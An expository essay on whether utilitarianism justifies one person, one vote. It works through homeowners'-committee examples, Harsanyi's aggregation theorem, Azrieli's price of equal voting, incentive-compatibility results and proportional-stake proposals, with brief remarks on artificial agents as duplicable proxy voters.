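# Equal voting weight from a utilitarian standpoint, for people and for artificial agents

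## Equal weight in the welfare sum and equal weight in the vote

Utilitarianism is the view that one choice is better than another when it produces more total welfare, counting everyone it affects. By the same standard, one voting rule is better than another when the expected sum of everyone's welfare is higher under it. This standard is familiar in social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies collective decisions. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) describe the welfare of the alternatives a rule elects as a common measure of the rule's quality, though they also examine other ways of combining welfare, including an egalitarian one.

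Many people regard one vote per person as a basic right. For a utilitarian, it is a conclusion that depends on premises about who the voters are and what they have to gain or lose. Those premises are open to question for people, and more so for artificial agents, which are computer programs that can act and vote for someone else and that their makers can duplicate.

### A committee of five

Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, introduce the problem with a homeowners' association that must decide whether to renovate its pool, a project that matters enormously to one member and hardly at all to another. Suppose that five members decide, with these invented numbers:

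| Member | Prefers | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | renovation | 6 |
| Omar | renovation | 4 |
| Ines | no renovation | 2 |
| Tom | no renovation | 2 |
| Lena | no renovation | 1 |

A member's *stake* is how much better or worse off she is under one alternative than under the other, measured here in units of welfare. Her *ballot* records which alternative she prefers, but not by how much. Her *voting weight* is the number her ballot adds to the side it supports. If every ballot weighs 1, the renovation loses three votes to two. Yet it would give Ruth and Omar 10 units and take 5 from the other three, so the majority has chosen the alternative with lower total welfare.

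Simple majority is an *anonymous rule*, meaning that its result depends only on how many ballots each side gets, not on who cast them. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, formally defines "one person, one vote" as this property. If S and S′ are equally large groups of supporters, an anonymous rule f gives f(S) = f(S′), so Ruth and Lena could swap ballots without changing the outcome. A rule that requires four votes out of five, or all five, is also anonymous, so a group with equal votes need not use a threshold of one half.

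Under a *weighted majority rule*, an alternative wins when the combined weight of its supporters exceeds a fixed quota. Let the five weights equal the five stakes, which add up to 15, and set the quota at 7.5. Ruth and Omar now have a combined weight of 10, so renovation passes. Ruth cannot carry a decision alone, since her weight of 6 is below the quota. More generally, matching weights to stakes maximises expected welfare under suitable assumptions.

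A group normally adopts its voting rule before it knows what it will vote on, so the rule has to rest on members' expected stakes across the decisions it will cover. Next year the question may be the car park, and Lena may be the one who cares.

If members wrote their stakes on the ballot, a member who wanted to win would write a large number. Azrieli and colleagues therefore look for rules under which everyone reports how much they care, all reports are treated alike and nobody has a reason to lie. They prove that with two voters no such rule does better than the best rule that only counts supporters, but with three or more, one sometimes does. In their example, two voters each stand to gain 10 or lose 100, a third stands to gain or lose 1, and expected welfare rises from about 2.6 to about 5. But the construction depends on everyone knowing how likely each voter is to hold each value, and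 it becomes impossible if honesty must be each voter's best choice whatever the others report, so for most practical purposes a ballot still records only which side a voter supports.

### Two equalities

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism, with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". According to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009), commentators usually take this as a reminder to legislators to count everyone's interests, not as a grant of individual rights. Mill himself took it to mean that one person's happiness counts for exactly as much as another's, provided the two are equal in degree, though the dictum is easy to read as a defence of equal votes.

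That proviso separates equality in the welfare sum from equality in the vote. Lena's one unit counts for as much as any one of Ruth's six. Treating Lena's whole stake as equal to Ruth's would count each unit of Lena's welfare six times, which the dictum forbids. Counting each unit equally is therefore the reason for giving the committee's members unequal votes.

Azrieli gives the limiting case, in which a utilitarian should let one person decide alone if everyone else is indifferent or nearly so. Suppose the committee is changed so that Ruth's stake is 10 and each of the other four members has a stake of 0.1. Each member is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the rest, and gains their stake whenever the decision goes their way. Under simple majority, every member gets their way in 11 cases out of 16, and the expected total is 7.15. If Ruth decides alone, she always gets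 her way, the others get theirs half the time, and the expected total is 10.2. The other four lose all their influence, but their combined expected welfare falls by less than 0.1 units.

One could object that a member with no influence today may have a great deal at stake in later decisions, and that Ruth would protect those interests poorly. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone's stakes remain so unequal over a long run of decisions. But the objection appeals to expected welfare, not to a right to an equal ballot, so it doesn't show that equal weight in the welfare sum entails equal weight in the vote. Mill saw no contradiction in affirming the dictum and also proposing extra votes for the educated.

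Majority voting can also disagree with the utilitarian sum in large electorates, because it adds up rankings rather than comparable amounts of welfare. According to *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), whether they agree depends on how the two policies' utilities are distributed across the population, which a vote count alone does not show. The paper also discusses a conjecture by Ely that voluntary voting might reduce the disagreement, since people who care more are more likely to turn out.

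### Harsanyi's theorem and its open weights

Talk of a welfare sum assumes that welfare is the sort of thing one should add. Mill and his successors took that for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument for it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. It has two main premises:

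- Each individual's preferences among lotteries, and the preferences of society as a whole, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. One can then assign a number, a utility, to each outcome so that a lottery ranks higher exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, society does too, and if in addition someone strictly prefers it, so does society. Economists call this the strong Pareto principle.

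Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, add a condition that Harsanyi had left implicit: for each person there is some pair of lotteries that matters to her and to nobody else. Social utility must then take the form

v₀(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

where p is a lottery, vᵢ(p) is person i's utility from it, c is a constant and every weight wᵢ is positive. In words, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The result has survived its first proof, which contained a mistake that later authors repaired, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026).

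The reason for adding utilities is easiest to see in an example with fruit from *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is the number *a* that makes her indifferent between the apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is defined in the same way. On the moral scale, the outcome in which each gets a banana scores 1, and the outcome in which each gets a coconut scores 0.

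Suppose Ann and Bob face two gambles on a coin. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Both gambles give Ann an even chance of her apple and Bob an even chance of his strawberry. Neither person has a reason to prefer one gamble, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good. The moral score x of apple-and-strawberry must therefore equal the score of Ann's apple (with a coconut for Bob) plus the score of Bob's strawberry (with a coconut for Ann). That is, x = aw + sv, where w is the moral score of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v is the score of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.

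The premises require only that w and v are positive and add up to 1. The Pareto principle makes both positive, and applying the formula to the outcome where Ann and Bob each get a banana gives w + v = 1. Someone could therefore set w at 0.9 and v at 0.1, giving Ann's scale nine times the weight of Bob's, and still satisfy all the premises.

Because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, one can always stretch Ann's scale and shrink Bob's until a weighted sum reads as a plain sum. This changes only the notation and does not make anyone more equal. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism, because he derived each person's utilities from that person's ranking alone, and such a ranking does not determine how their units of utility compare with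 anyone else's. But she defends him against a different charge, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities derived from lotteries need not measure well-being at all. She replies that earlier utilitarians had never settled which quantity "well-being" referred to, so Harsanyi was entitled to settle it.

Moving from weighted sums to Bentham's dictum requires assuming that gains and losses can be compared between persons, and saying how. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that Kenneth Arrow denied in 1951 that such comparisons had any meaning. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, counters with the example of someone deciding which friend should have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, who will compare the friends' gains by asking who would enjoy it most. Such judgements often go wrong, particularly across cultures, but he holds that a fallible comparison is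 still meaningful. He concedes that we may be unable to make some comparisons, such as judging how much pleasure devotees really get from an art form that the observer does not enjoy. The ticket example seems enough to show that people make comparisons and act on them, but it does not supply a unit precise enough to set anyone's voting weight.

Karni and Weymark propose a unit by scoring each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. They add an impartiality axiom, under which society is indifferent when two people disagree with equal strength on this scale and everyone else is indifferent. It follows that everyone's well-being has equal weight. They acknowledge that the scale is a moral choice, one that treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they do not. The choice has large effects on votes. If renovation and no renovation were the only outcomes on the scale,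 every committee member would have a stake of exactly 1, and the option with more supporters would have the higher sum. Ruth's stake is larger than the others' only when the scale also includes the other things that could happen to the five of them.

Azrieli instead measures a stake by what a person would pay to get her way. This puts everyone's stakes on a single scale, but the measure also reflects wealth, since a rich member may offer more for a trifle than a poor member can offer for something she needs. Azrieli mentions that richer citizens' votes counted for more in ancient Rome, on the reasoning that people with more money had more at stake. A utilitarian who uses the monetary measure without correcting for wealth comes close to the Roman view.

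The theorem also assumes a fixed population. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the design of an AI that would act on humanity's combined preferences. It warns that if the population can change, people gain an incentive to create, destroy or modify others to shift the sum in their favor. The weights matter unless everyone has the same utility function, in which case every positive weighting produces the same ranking.

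### What a ballot can carry

So far, each voter has voted in their own interest. Ruth votes for the pool because she will swim in it, so her vote is a rough indication of what would increase her welfare.

A voter may also act for someone else, in which case the ballot represents that other party's interest. Azrieli's example is the United States Senate, where each state has two senators whatever its population. If a state's stake grows with the number of its residents, California has far more to gain or lose from a bill than South Dakota, though their senators' votes count equally. An artificial agent that votes on behalf of a person or an organisation, its *principal*, is in a similar position. Suppose that Ines, Tom and Lena were Ruth's appointees and voted as she told them. Ruth would then control four of the five ballots, but those four would represent only her own stake of 6 units.

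A ballot may instead carry information. Suppose all five members want the cheapest safe repair and disagree only about whether the old concrete will last another ten years. They have no opposed interests to add up, so each ballot is evidence about the concrete. An engineer's opinion deserves more attention here than Ruth's, regardless of how much she loves swimming. The published version of Azrieli's *The price of 'one person, one vote'* (2018) covers differences among voters both in their stakes and in the quality of their information about the right course of action.

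Actual ballots mix judgements with interests. Azrieli observes that when an academic department votes on hiring a candidate, the members who work in the candidate's field have the most to gain or lose. They presumably also know the candidate's work best. Their votes reflect both a judgement of the candidate's quality and a wish to see their own field grow, and nobody counting the votes can tell how much each contributed.

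## The argument for one vote per person

Azrieli derives the best voting weights for a group that knows only its members' expected stakes, and one vote per person is a special case.

### From expected stakes to voting weights

Suppose a group must choose between alternatives A and B. Before the vote nobody knows which one voter i will prefer, or how strongly. Let aᵢ be her expected stake if she turns out to prefer A, and bᵢ her expected stake if she turns out to prefer B. Since the ballots show only which side each voter is on, the best available estimate of what A's supporters would gain from A is the sum of their aᵢ, and the best estimate of what A's opponents would lose is the sum of their bᵢ. Choosing A raises expected welfare exactly when

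sum of aᵢ over supporters > sum of bᵢ over opponents.

A voting rule can choose the winner separately for each possible set of supporters. A rule that always chooses the option with the greatest expected welfare, given who supports it, therefore has the highest expected welfare of any rule that uses ballots recording only which option each voter supports.

One line of algebra turns the test into a count of weighted votes. Adding the supporters' bᵢ to both sides gives

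sum of (aᵢ + bᵢ) over supporters > sum of bᵢ over all voters.

The right-hand side is the same however people vote, so it serves as a quota. Each supporter adds a fixed number to the left-hand side. The best rule is therefore a weighted majority rule in which voter i has weight aᵢ + bᵢ.

A voter's weight is the sum of her two stakes, aᵢ + bᵢ, because switching from B to A adds her gain of aᵢ to the supporters' total and removes her loss of bᵢ from the opponents' total. If Lena expects to gain 5 from a project when she likes it and lose 1 when she does not, her weight is 6. Tom has the same weight if he expects to gain 3 when he likes the project and lose 3 when he does not.

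The formula contains no term for how likely a voter is to prefer A, so a member who favours nearly every building project gets the same weight as an unpredictable member with the same stakes. Voters also have no reason to vote against their own preferences, because a ballot for A can never make A lose.

If aᵢ + bᵢ is the same for everyone, all the weights are equal and the best rule is anonymous. The threshold is a separate matter. When every voter has the same a and the same b, A should win if its supporters number more than

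n × b / (a + b),

where n is the number of voters. Azrieli and colleagues give the same threshold for voters with identical prospects. If a = b, it is half of the voters, which is simple majority. But suppose that each of the five homeowners expects to gain 1 from a renovation she likes and to lose 2 from one she dislikes. The threshold is then 3⅓, so a renovation needs four votes. With three supporters the group would gain 3 and lose 4; with four it would gain 4 and lose 2. Everyone still has one vote, but the group needs a qualified majority, meaning a fixed share of the votes above one half.

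### Three voters with equal stakes

The smallest interesting case has three voters, say Ruth, Omar and Ines. Each has a stake of 1 and is equally likely to prefer either alternative, independently of the others. Azrieli's welfare formula adds a voter's stake if the decision goes their way and subtracts it if the decision goes against them. The earlier example in which Ruth decided alone counted a lost vote as zero, which changes the totals but not the ranking of rules. There are eight equally likely combinations of votes.

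| Ballots | Cases out of 8 | Total welfare under majority rule | Total welfare if Ruth decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruth and one other outnumber the third | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth stands alone | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1 |

The two rules differ only when Ruth stands alone. In those cases her decision pleases one person and disappoints two.

The same comparison works with probabilities. Under majority rule a voter loses only if both of the others disagree with her, so each voter is on the winning side three times out of four. If Ruth decides, she always wins and the others each win half the time, so the average is two thirds. If everyone has the same stake, maximising expected welfare means maximising this average.

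Equal votes alone do not guarantee a good result. If A needs all three votes to win, the rule is still anonymous, but a single opponent defeats two supporters in three of the eight cases. The expected total falls to 0.75, which is lower than when Ruth decides.

### From Rae to Azrieli and Kim

Research on the welfare effects of voting rules began with the chance of being on the winning side. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, imagined a typical committee member, whom he called Ego, and asked how many members should have to agree before the committee imposes a policy, from one, where anyone can act alone, to all of them. Ego loses when the committee rejects a proposal she supports or imposes one she opposes. Rae found that simple majority makes these outcomes least frequent, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved this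 mathematically. The proof assumes that Ego does not know her future preferences and that members vote independently.

Rae also assumed that all issues arouse equally intense preferences, because he saw the problem of intensity as theoretically intractable. He did consider people who mind unwanted change more than unwanted delay, and called their attitudes "positional preferences". These correspond to a difference between a and b, and they can justify a qualified majority.

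The theorem is incomplete as an argument for one vote per person, because every rule Rae compared already gives each member one vote. His result concerns only where to set the threshold. To support equal votes, the comparison must also include rules with unequal votes.

*Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) covers rules for choosing between two alternatives without payments, when each voter's preferences are private and independent of the others'. A rule may treat voters differently and take into account how strongly they say they feel, provided that it gives them no reason to lie. The best such rule for a utilitarian is a weighted majority rule, with weights that correspond to what each voter expects to gain from having her favourite alternative win. Voters with equal expected gains therefore get equal votes. Kenneth May's older defence of majority rule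 assumes this equality, which a utilitarian needs to derive. He proved in 1952 that majority rule alone satisfies four conditions, one of which is anonymity, the requirement that voters be treated alike.

Azrieli and Kim also prove a result that does not rely on adding up welfare. They judge voting rules at the point when voters already know their own preferences. An honest rule meets their standard if no other honest rule would be at least as good for every voter and better for some. The rules that meet it are exactly the weighted majority rules. Many sets of weights qualify, so the standard does not single out equal ones.

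No single voter can gain by misrepresenting her preference under majority rule, but Rae noticed that a coalition can gain through a binding agreement. If three members of a committee of five with independent preferences agree to settle every question among themselves by majority and then vote together, each of the three gets her way 12 times out of 16 instead of 11. The other two drop to 8 times out of 16. With stakes of 1, the expected total falls from 1.875 to 1.5, because the two lose more than the three gain.

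### Why voters cannot simply report their stakes

A rule that used voters' actual stakes could do better than one based on expected stakes, but voters who reported their own stakes would be tempted to exaggerate.

Schmitz and Tröger work out how much this matters in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (2010; final version 2012). Honest reporting is possible only if all supporters of A, however strongly they feel, give it the same chance of being chosen, averaged over what the others might report. Otherwise every supporter would make whichever report helped A most. The same holds among A's opponents.

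A rule can still use the reported numbers, but they make no difference on average. In an example with two voters, each values B at −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. B wins if both reports are positive, a coin toss decides if they add up to zero, and otherwise A wins. A supporter of B who reports 2 gets a coin toss against an opponent who reports −2 and loses to one who reports −1. If she reports 1, she gets a coin toss against −1 and loses to −2. B wins with probability 5/8 either way.

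Schmitz and Tröger use this fact to prove a stronger result than Rae's. If voters have identical prospects, neither alternative is favored in advance, and preferences are independent, then majority rule is the best of all anonymous rules that give voters no reason to lie, including rules that use reported intensities or lotteries. Azrieli and colleagues found cases in which reported intensities could help, but in all of those cases voters had different prospects.

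Charging people for strong claims would discourage exaggeration. Suppose a renovation benefits Ruth by 3 units and harms Ines and Tom by 1 each, raising total welfare by 1. Under a standard pricing scheme, Ruth gets the renovation if she pays 2, the loss she imposes on the others. If that money goes to Ines and Tom, they have a reason to overstate their losses and collect more. If it leaves the group, the group ends up 1 unit worse off than without the renovation.

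Drexl and Kleiner, in *Why Voting?*, show that this problem is general. They consider schemes in which names do not affect the decision, honesty is each person's best strategy whatever others report, no outside subsidy is needed, and people are willing to take part. Under those conditions, the group cannot return any of the payments to its members. For a broad class of preference distributions, the loss of those payments outweighs the benefit of better decisions, and a qualified majority vote without payments is best.

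The result depends on strict conditions. Drexl and Kleiner acknowledge that if honesty only has to be a voter's best strategy on average, given correct beliefs about the other voters, a known scheme achieves the ideal decision and wastes nothing. Quadratic voting, in which people buy extra votes at a rising price, also relies on this weaker condition. According to Schmitz and Tröger, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that groups can also come arbitrarily close to the ideal by linking enough independent decisions of the same kind. A voter with a limited supply of strong claims has a reason to save them for the questions she cares about. So the case for plain ballots is strongest for isolated decisions and for groups that know little about their members' preferences.

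### When the minority feels more strongly

The derivation of the weights used each voter's expected stake without regard to how the others voted. That is valid only if we can learn nothing from the others' votes about how strongly she feels. Schmitz and Tröger construct an example in which the votes do carry such information and majority rule does badly.

Suppose a committee of three must use the same voting rule for every proposal. Half of the proposals are like a wheelchair ramp, which each member has a one in ten chance of needing badly (a value of 3) and otherwise mildly resents because of the cost (a value of −1). The other half are like a late-night party, which each member has a one in ten chance of dreading (a value of −3) and otherwise would mildly enjoy (a value of 1).

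Suppose that one member votes for a proposal and two vote against it. This pattern is nine times as likely for a ramp as for a party. A ramp would bring the committee 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 unit, and a party would bring it 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. On average, adopting the proposal is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units, even though the majority opposes it. When two members are in favour and one is against, adopting it is worth −0.4 units on average, so rejection is better.

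The committee cannot simply let the smaller side win, because members would then have a reason to vote against their own preferences. Among the rules that never give members such a reason, the best one here adopts a unanimous decision and tosses a coin when members disagree. Even picking a member at random to decide does better than majority rule. Schmitz and Tröger find that a rule favouring the lone dissenter can do better still for suitable numbers, but they regard it as fragile because its success depends on what voters believe about one another.

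Correlation in itself does no harm. If a military threat makes everyone more inclined to support defence spending, majority rule remains the best of the rules under which honesty is always safe. Where every stake has the same size, members may agree or disagree in any pattern without upsetting the result. The danger arises when being outnumbered is a sign of having more to lose. (Representatives of whole populations are another case, since their best weights depend on how far their constituents' interests coincide.)

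How often this happens is an empirical question, but it seems plausible for decisions that spread a small benefit widely and concentrate the losses on a few people. The coin toss and the random choice of a decider still treat all members alike, so in this example correlation undermines the case for the majority threshold but not the case for equal treatment.

### If nothing tells the voters apart

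The argument for equal treatment relies on the voters being interchangeable. Suppose the rule's designer can swap any two voters' names without changing the probabilities she assigns to their preferences. Then she can also swap their names in whatever rule she thinks best, however unequal, without changing the expected total welfare. If that rule lets Ruth decide, for example, letting Omar decide instead would be equally good in expectation, because nothing the designer knows distinguishes him from Ruth.

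She can list every possible reassignment of names (three voters have six) and draw one at random before each vote. The resulting rule treats everyone alike. Every reassigned rule has the same expected welfare, so their average does too. Azrieli and colleagues add that if the original rule gave nobody a reason to lie, the averaged rule doesn't either. So when voters are interchangeable, some anonymous rule is always among the best.

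In this example, though, the averaged rule is a lottery over who decides. Its expected total is 1, the same as under Ruth's rule, while majority rule yields 1.5. The permutation argument therefore proves that equal treatment need not reduce welfare, but the earlier arithmetic is needed to show that equal votes can increase it. Drexl and Kleiner also caution that people who were equal before such a lottery may be treated very differently after it, and experiments suggest that people care about that as well.

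The argument can hold even when voters have unequal stakes. Suppose that one of the three voters has a stake of 10 and the others have stakes of 1, but nobody can tell which is which. Each then has an expected stake of 4, so equal votes are best, and majority rule yields an expected total of 6. If the group knew who had the largest stake, it could let that voter decide and reach an expected total of 10. Without that knowledge, no assignment of weights can raise the expected total above 6.

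An observable trait can break the symmetry between voters. Azrieli mentions citizens living abroad, who probably have less at stake in a national election, and people living next to a proposed park. Once the designer can see such a difference, swapping voters' names changes her expectations, so she can no longer justify equal votes by ignorance.

Assuming that the designer knows even less does not justify equal votes. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) suppose that the designer cannot assign any probabilities to voters' preferences. They call a rule robust if, whatever the true probabilities are, at least one person gets her way more than half the time. The robust rules are the weighted majority rules that never produce ties. But one of these rules gives Ruth a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0, and it is robust because she always gets her way. To justify equal votes, the designer needs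 a positive reason to treat the voters as interchangeable.

### Hayden's objection

The legal scholar Hayden argues in *The False Promise of One Person, One Vote* (2003) that American courts, politicians and the public mistake the standard for an objective one. The standard's appeal is clear when a district of 20,000 people and a district of 5,000 each elect one representative. Voters in the larger district have less power, and redrawing the boundaries looks like a matter of arithmetic.

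Hayden replies that votes reveal preferences, so weighting votes means comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which nobody can do without a value judgment. Choosing equal weights also requires one. Faced with this difficulty, he writes, we have "thrown up our hands and opted to assign them all equal weights".

In the three-voter example, suppose each unit of Ruth's welfare counts three times, which Harsanyi's theorem permits. Majority rule then scores 2.5, and letting Ruth decide scores 3. Letting her decide scores higher whenever her units count for more than twice anyone else's. Hayden is therefore right about the choice between equal and unequal votes, because one cannot derive equal votes from the sum of welfare without first deciding how to compare different people's welfare.

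However, he would be wrong to say the same about the choice between majority rule and other rules that treat voters equally. Majority rule gives each of the three voters a 3/4 chance of getting her way, while a lottery over who decides gives each a 2/3 chance. All three therefore prefer majority rule, whatever units anyone uses to measure their welfare. Schmitz and Tröger point out that their own comparisons of voting rules don't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, as long as the voters have identical prospects and the rules are anonymous.

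Ignorance can supply only part of the missing judgment, because what the designer can see depends on how she measures stakes. A rich voter and a poor one look different from the start if she measures stakes by willingness to pay, but they may look the same on Karni and Weymark's scale, which runs from each person's worst outcome to the best. She has to choose a scale before she can appeal to ignorance, and that choice is the kind of value judgment Hayden has in mind.

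In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey openly make the value judgment that power should be proportional to people's stakes. They measure stakes by human flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to justify extra power. They accept equal votes in general elections because citizens' stakes are roughly comparable. They also show that weighted majority voting can rank options the same way as a moral theory that gives priority to the worse off, if the weights for each decision reflect that priority. For instance, if the theory adds up the square roots of people's well-being, someone who would rise from 1 to 4 gets a weight of 1, and someone who would rise from 16 to 19 gets about 0.36. A plain utilitarian would agree that both people gain 3 units of well-being, but would give them the same weight because utilitarianism values equal gains equally.

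Hayden's objection thus defeats the claim that equal votes are neutral. It does less damage to the utilitarian argument, which always relied on comparisons between persons. But a utilitarian who defends one vote per person has to defend a particular comparison, and cannot treat equality as the default when comparison fails.

### The premises

The models also assume a fixed set of voters. Rae's article begins once "a political community has decided which of its members are to participate", and the later theorems take the number of voters, n, as given. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are unusual in using one principle to decide both who votes and how much weight each vote gets. On their view, everyone with a stake, and no one else, should have some power.

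Azrieli's weighting also gives zero weight to a voter with no stake, but one vote per person gives everyone on the roll a full vote. If Ruth could enrol two friends who have no stake and vote as she asks, she would control three of the five ballots, enough to decide the outcome alone. The expected total would then fall from 1.5 to 1.

With that assumption included, the argument for one vote per person, decided by simple majority, rests on eight premises:

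1. A voting rule is better the higher the expected sum of welfare under it, and one person's gains are comparable with another's.
2. The group chooses between two alternatives.
3. Each voter supports the alternative that is better for her, and no coalition binds its members to vote together.
4. The way other people vote gives no information about how strongly a voter feels. If this fails among interchangeable voters, simple majority may no longer be best, but equal treatment still costs nothing.
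5. The sum aᵢ + bᵢ is the same for every voter, as far as anyone designing the rule can tell. This is the premise that makes the weights equal.
6. The group has no cheap and reliable way to learn how strongly each voter feels about the decision at hand.
7. Voters expect to have as much at stake when they prefer A as when they prefer B. Without this premise, equal votes may call for a threshold other than one half.
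8. The set of voters is settled before the vote, and nobody can enlarge it in order to win.

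## When people's stakes or knowledge differ

Equal votes may no longer be the best rule once the designer can see that some voters have more at stake than others. The welfare a group loses by keeping equal votes depends on how much the stakes differ, and some groups lose nothing.

### The price of one person, one vote

Azrieli measures the loss by comparing two rules. Let W* be the expected welfare under the best rule of any kind, and W** the expected welfare under the best anonymous rule. The *price of one person, one vote* is

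price = 1 − W** / W*

or the share of attainable expected welfare that a group gives up by treating all ballots alike.

Suppose Ruth has a stake of 3 in the pool renovation, and Omar and Ines each have a stake of 1. Each is equally likely to favour either side, independently of the others. As before, a voter on the losing side loses their stake. The best weights match the stakes, and since Ruth's weight of 3 is more than half of the total, she decides alone.

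| Ballots | Cases out of 8 | Welfare under simple majority | Welfare if Ruth decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ruth and one other outnumber the third | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ruth stands alone | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 3 |

The proportional loss from equal voting is 1 − 2.5/3, or one sixth. If the stakes were 2, 2 and 1, the loss would be zero, because any two voters would outweigh the third and the weighted rule would always pick the same winner as simple majority.

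Azrieli proves that the price never falls when stakes become more unequal, provided that all voters are equally likely to favour A, vote independently, and have the same stake whichever side they favour. Under these conditions W** depends only on the sum of the stakes, so moving one unit of stake from Ruth to Omar leaves W** at 2.5 but lowers W* from 3 to 2.5.

Under the same conditions, the loss from equal voting is greatest when each voter is equally likely to go either way. If all three instead favour renovation with probability 0.9, Ruth disagrees with both other voters in 9% of votes rather than 25%, and the loss falls from about 17% to about 4%. Equal votes lose little where landslides are common, because most rules then pick the same winner.

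The worst case for equal weights is a group in which one member cares and the rest are almost indifferent. In a large group, that member gets her way under simple majority only slightly more than half the time. The welfare loss is 50% with three voters, 62.5% with five and about 99% with 10,000.

Few electorates are that lopsided. For a large one with even chances and no handful of dominant voters, a standard approximation to Azrieli's formulas gives

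price ≈ 1 − (average stake) / (square root of the average squared stake).

| Stakes in a large electorate | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Half the voters have 1, half have 2 | 5% |
| Half have 1, half have 3 | 11% |
| 90% have 1, 10% have 10 | 42% |
| 99% have 1, 1% have 100 | 80% |

A utilitarian can accept equal votes when people's stakes differ moderately, but they can greatly reduce total welfare when a small part of the electorate has many times more to gain or lose than everyone else.

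When some voters are more predictable than others, equal voting weight can lose more welfare even if stakes are more equal. Suppose Ruth almost always wants renovation, while Omar and Ines are equally likely to go either way. With stakes of 4 for Ruth and 1 each for Omar and Ines, renovation is almost always the better choice, and an anonymous rule that requires a single vote in favour nearly always gives the right result. If the stakes are instead 1.5 for Ruth, 3.5 for Omar and 1 for Ines, they are more equal, but renovation is better only when Omar wants it, and a count of two votes in favour does not show whether the second came from Omar or Ines. The share of welfare lost to equal voting weight rises from about zero to about one seventh.

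### An anonymous rule that uses reported stakes

This loss comes from two restrictions together. The group treats all ballots alike, and each ballot records only which side the voter supports. In the three-voter example from Azrieli and colleagues, a rule that uses reported stakes does better than any count of ballots, which shows that the second restriction can account for much of the loss.

Let Ruth and Omar be the two who gain 10 from a reform or lose 100, and Ines the one who gains or loses 1, all with even chances. If the group only counts ballots, its best anonymous rule is to require unanimity, because a lone opponent is usually someone who would lose 100. The reform then passes one time in eight and brings 21 units, so expected welfare is 21/8. Their improved rule asks for numbers and also adopts the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, whoever made them. That adds 19 units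 one time in eight and raises expected welfare to 5. No rule of any kind does better here, so the price falls from 47.5% to zero. (These are limiting values, since the theorem gives every voter a tiny chance of holding any of the four values.)

When Ines dislikes the reform, she might falsely claim that she would lose 100. This would block the reform in the one case in four where Ruth and Omar both want it. To remove the incentive to lie, the rule also adopts the reform when all three voters report −100. Her lie would then also bring about the reform in the one case in four where Ruth and Omar both oppose it, so on average she would gain nothing from it.

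But this works only because the two chances are equal. If Ruth and Omar each favoured the reform with probability 0.6, both would want it 36% of the time and both would oppose it 16% of the time. By lying, Ines would cut the chance of a reform she dislikes from 36% to 16%. A homeowners' association could hardly know its members' probabilities well enough to build such a rule. The example is more useful for showing that when a group loses welfare, equal treatment need not be the cause.

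### Power in proportion to stakes

If a group cannot rely on its members' reports, it could base voting weights on what it can observe. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who want power to be proportional to stakes, argue that equal votes can themselves be disrespectful, because they subject people with much at stake to the will of people who are barely affected. They also think their principle describes existing practice better than equality does. For example, towns decide their own matters without consulting the whole country. Individual rights are the extreme case, in which a person has all the power over what she thinks or where she lives because only she has a stake in it.

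The scheme gives each voter a separate weight for each pair of options, which also removes a well-known defect of majority rule. Suppose three people value three options as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Omar | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Ines | 1 | 0 | 2 |

By simple majority, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no option beats both of the others. But in the contest between C and A, Omar and Ines have 1 unit each at stake and Ruth has 10. When votes are weighted by stakes, A beats both other options and also has the highest total.

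Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a group able to measure stakes finely may still need to vote, because people often know how much others have at stake without knowing which outcome would benefit them. For example, everyone can see that a proposed park would affect the people living beside it most, but somebody still has to ask them whether they would gain or lose.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also support weights in proportion to how far a decision affects each person, but they object to adjusting them in favour of the worse off. A disadvantaged voter may use his extra weight to elect someone whose policies harm him, then get still more weight as a result and help to re-elect her. They also claim that the proposal gives two equally well-off people the same stake even if a decision matters hugely to one and hardly at all to the other.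 This seems to misread the proposal, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula uses the difference the decision makes to each person.

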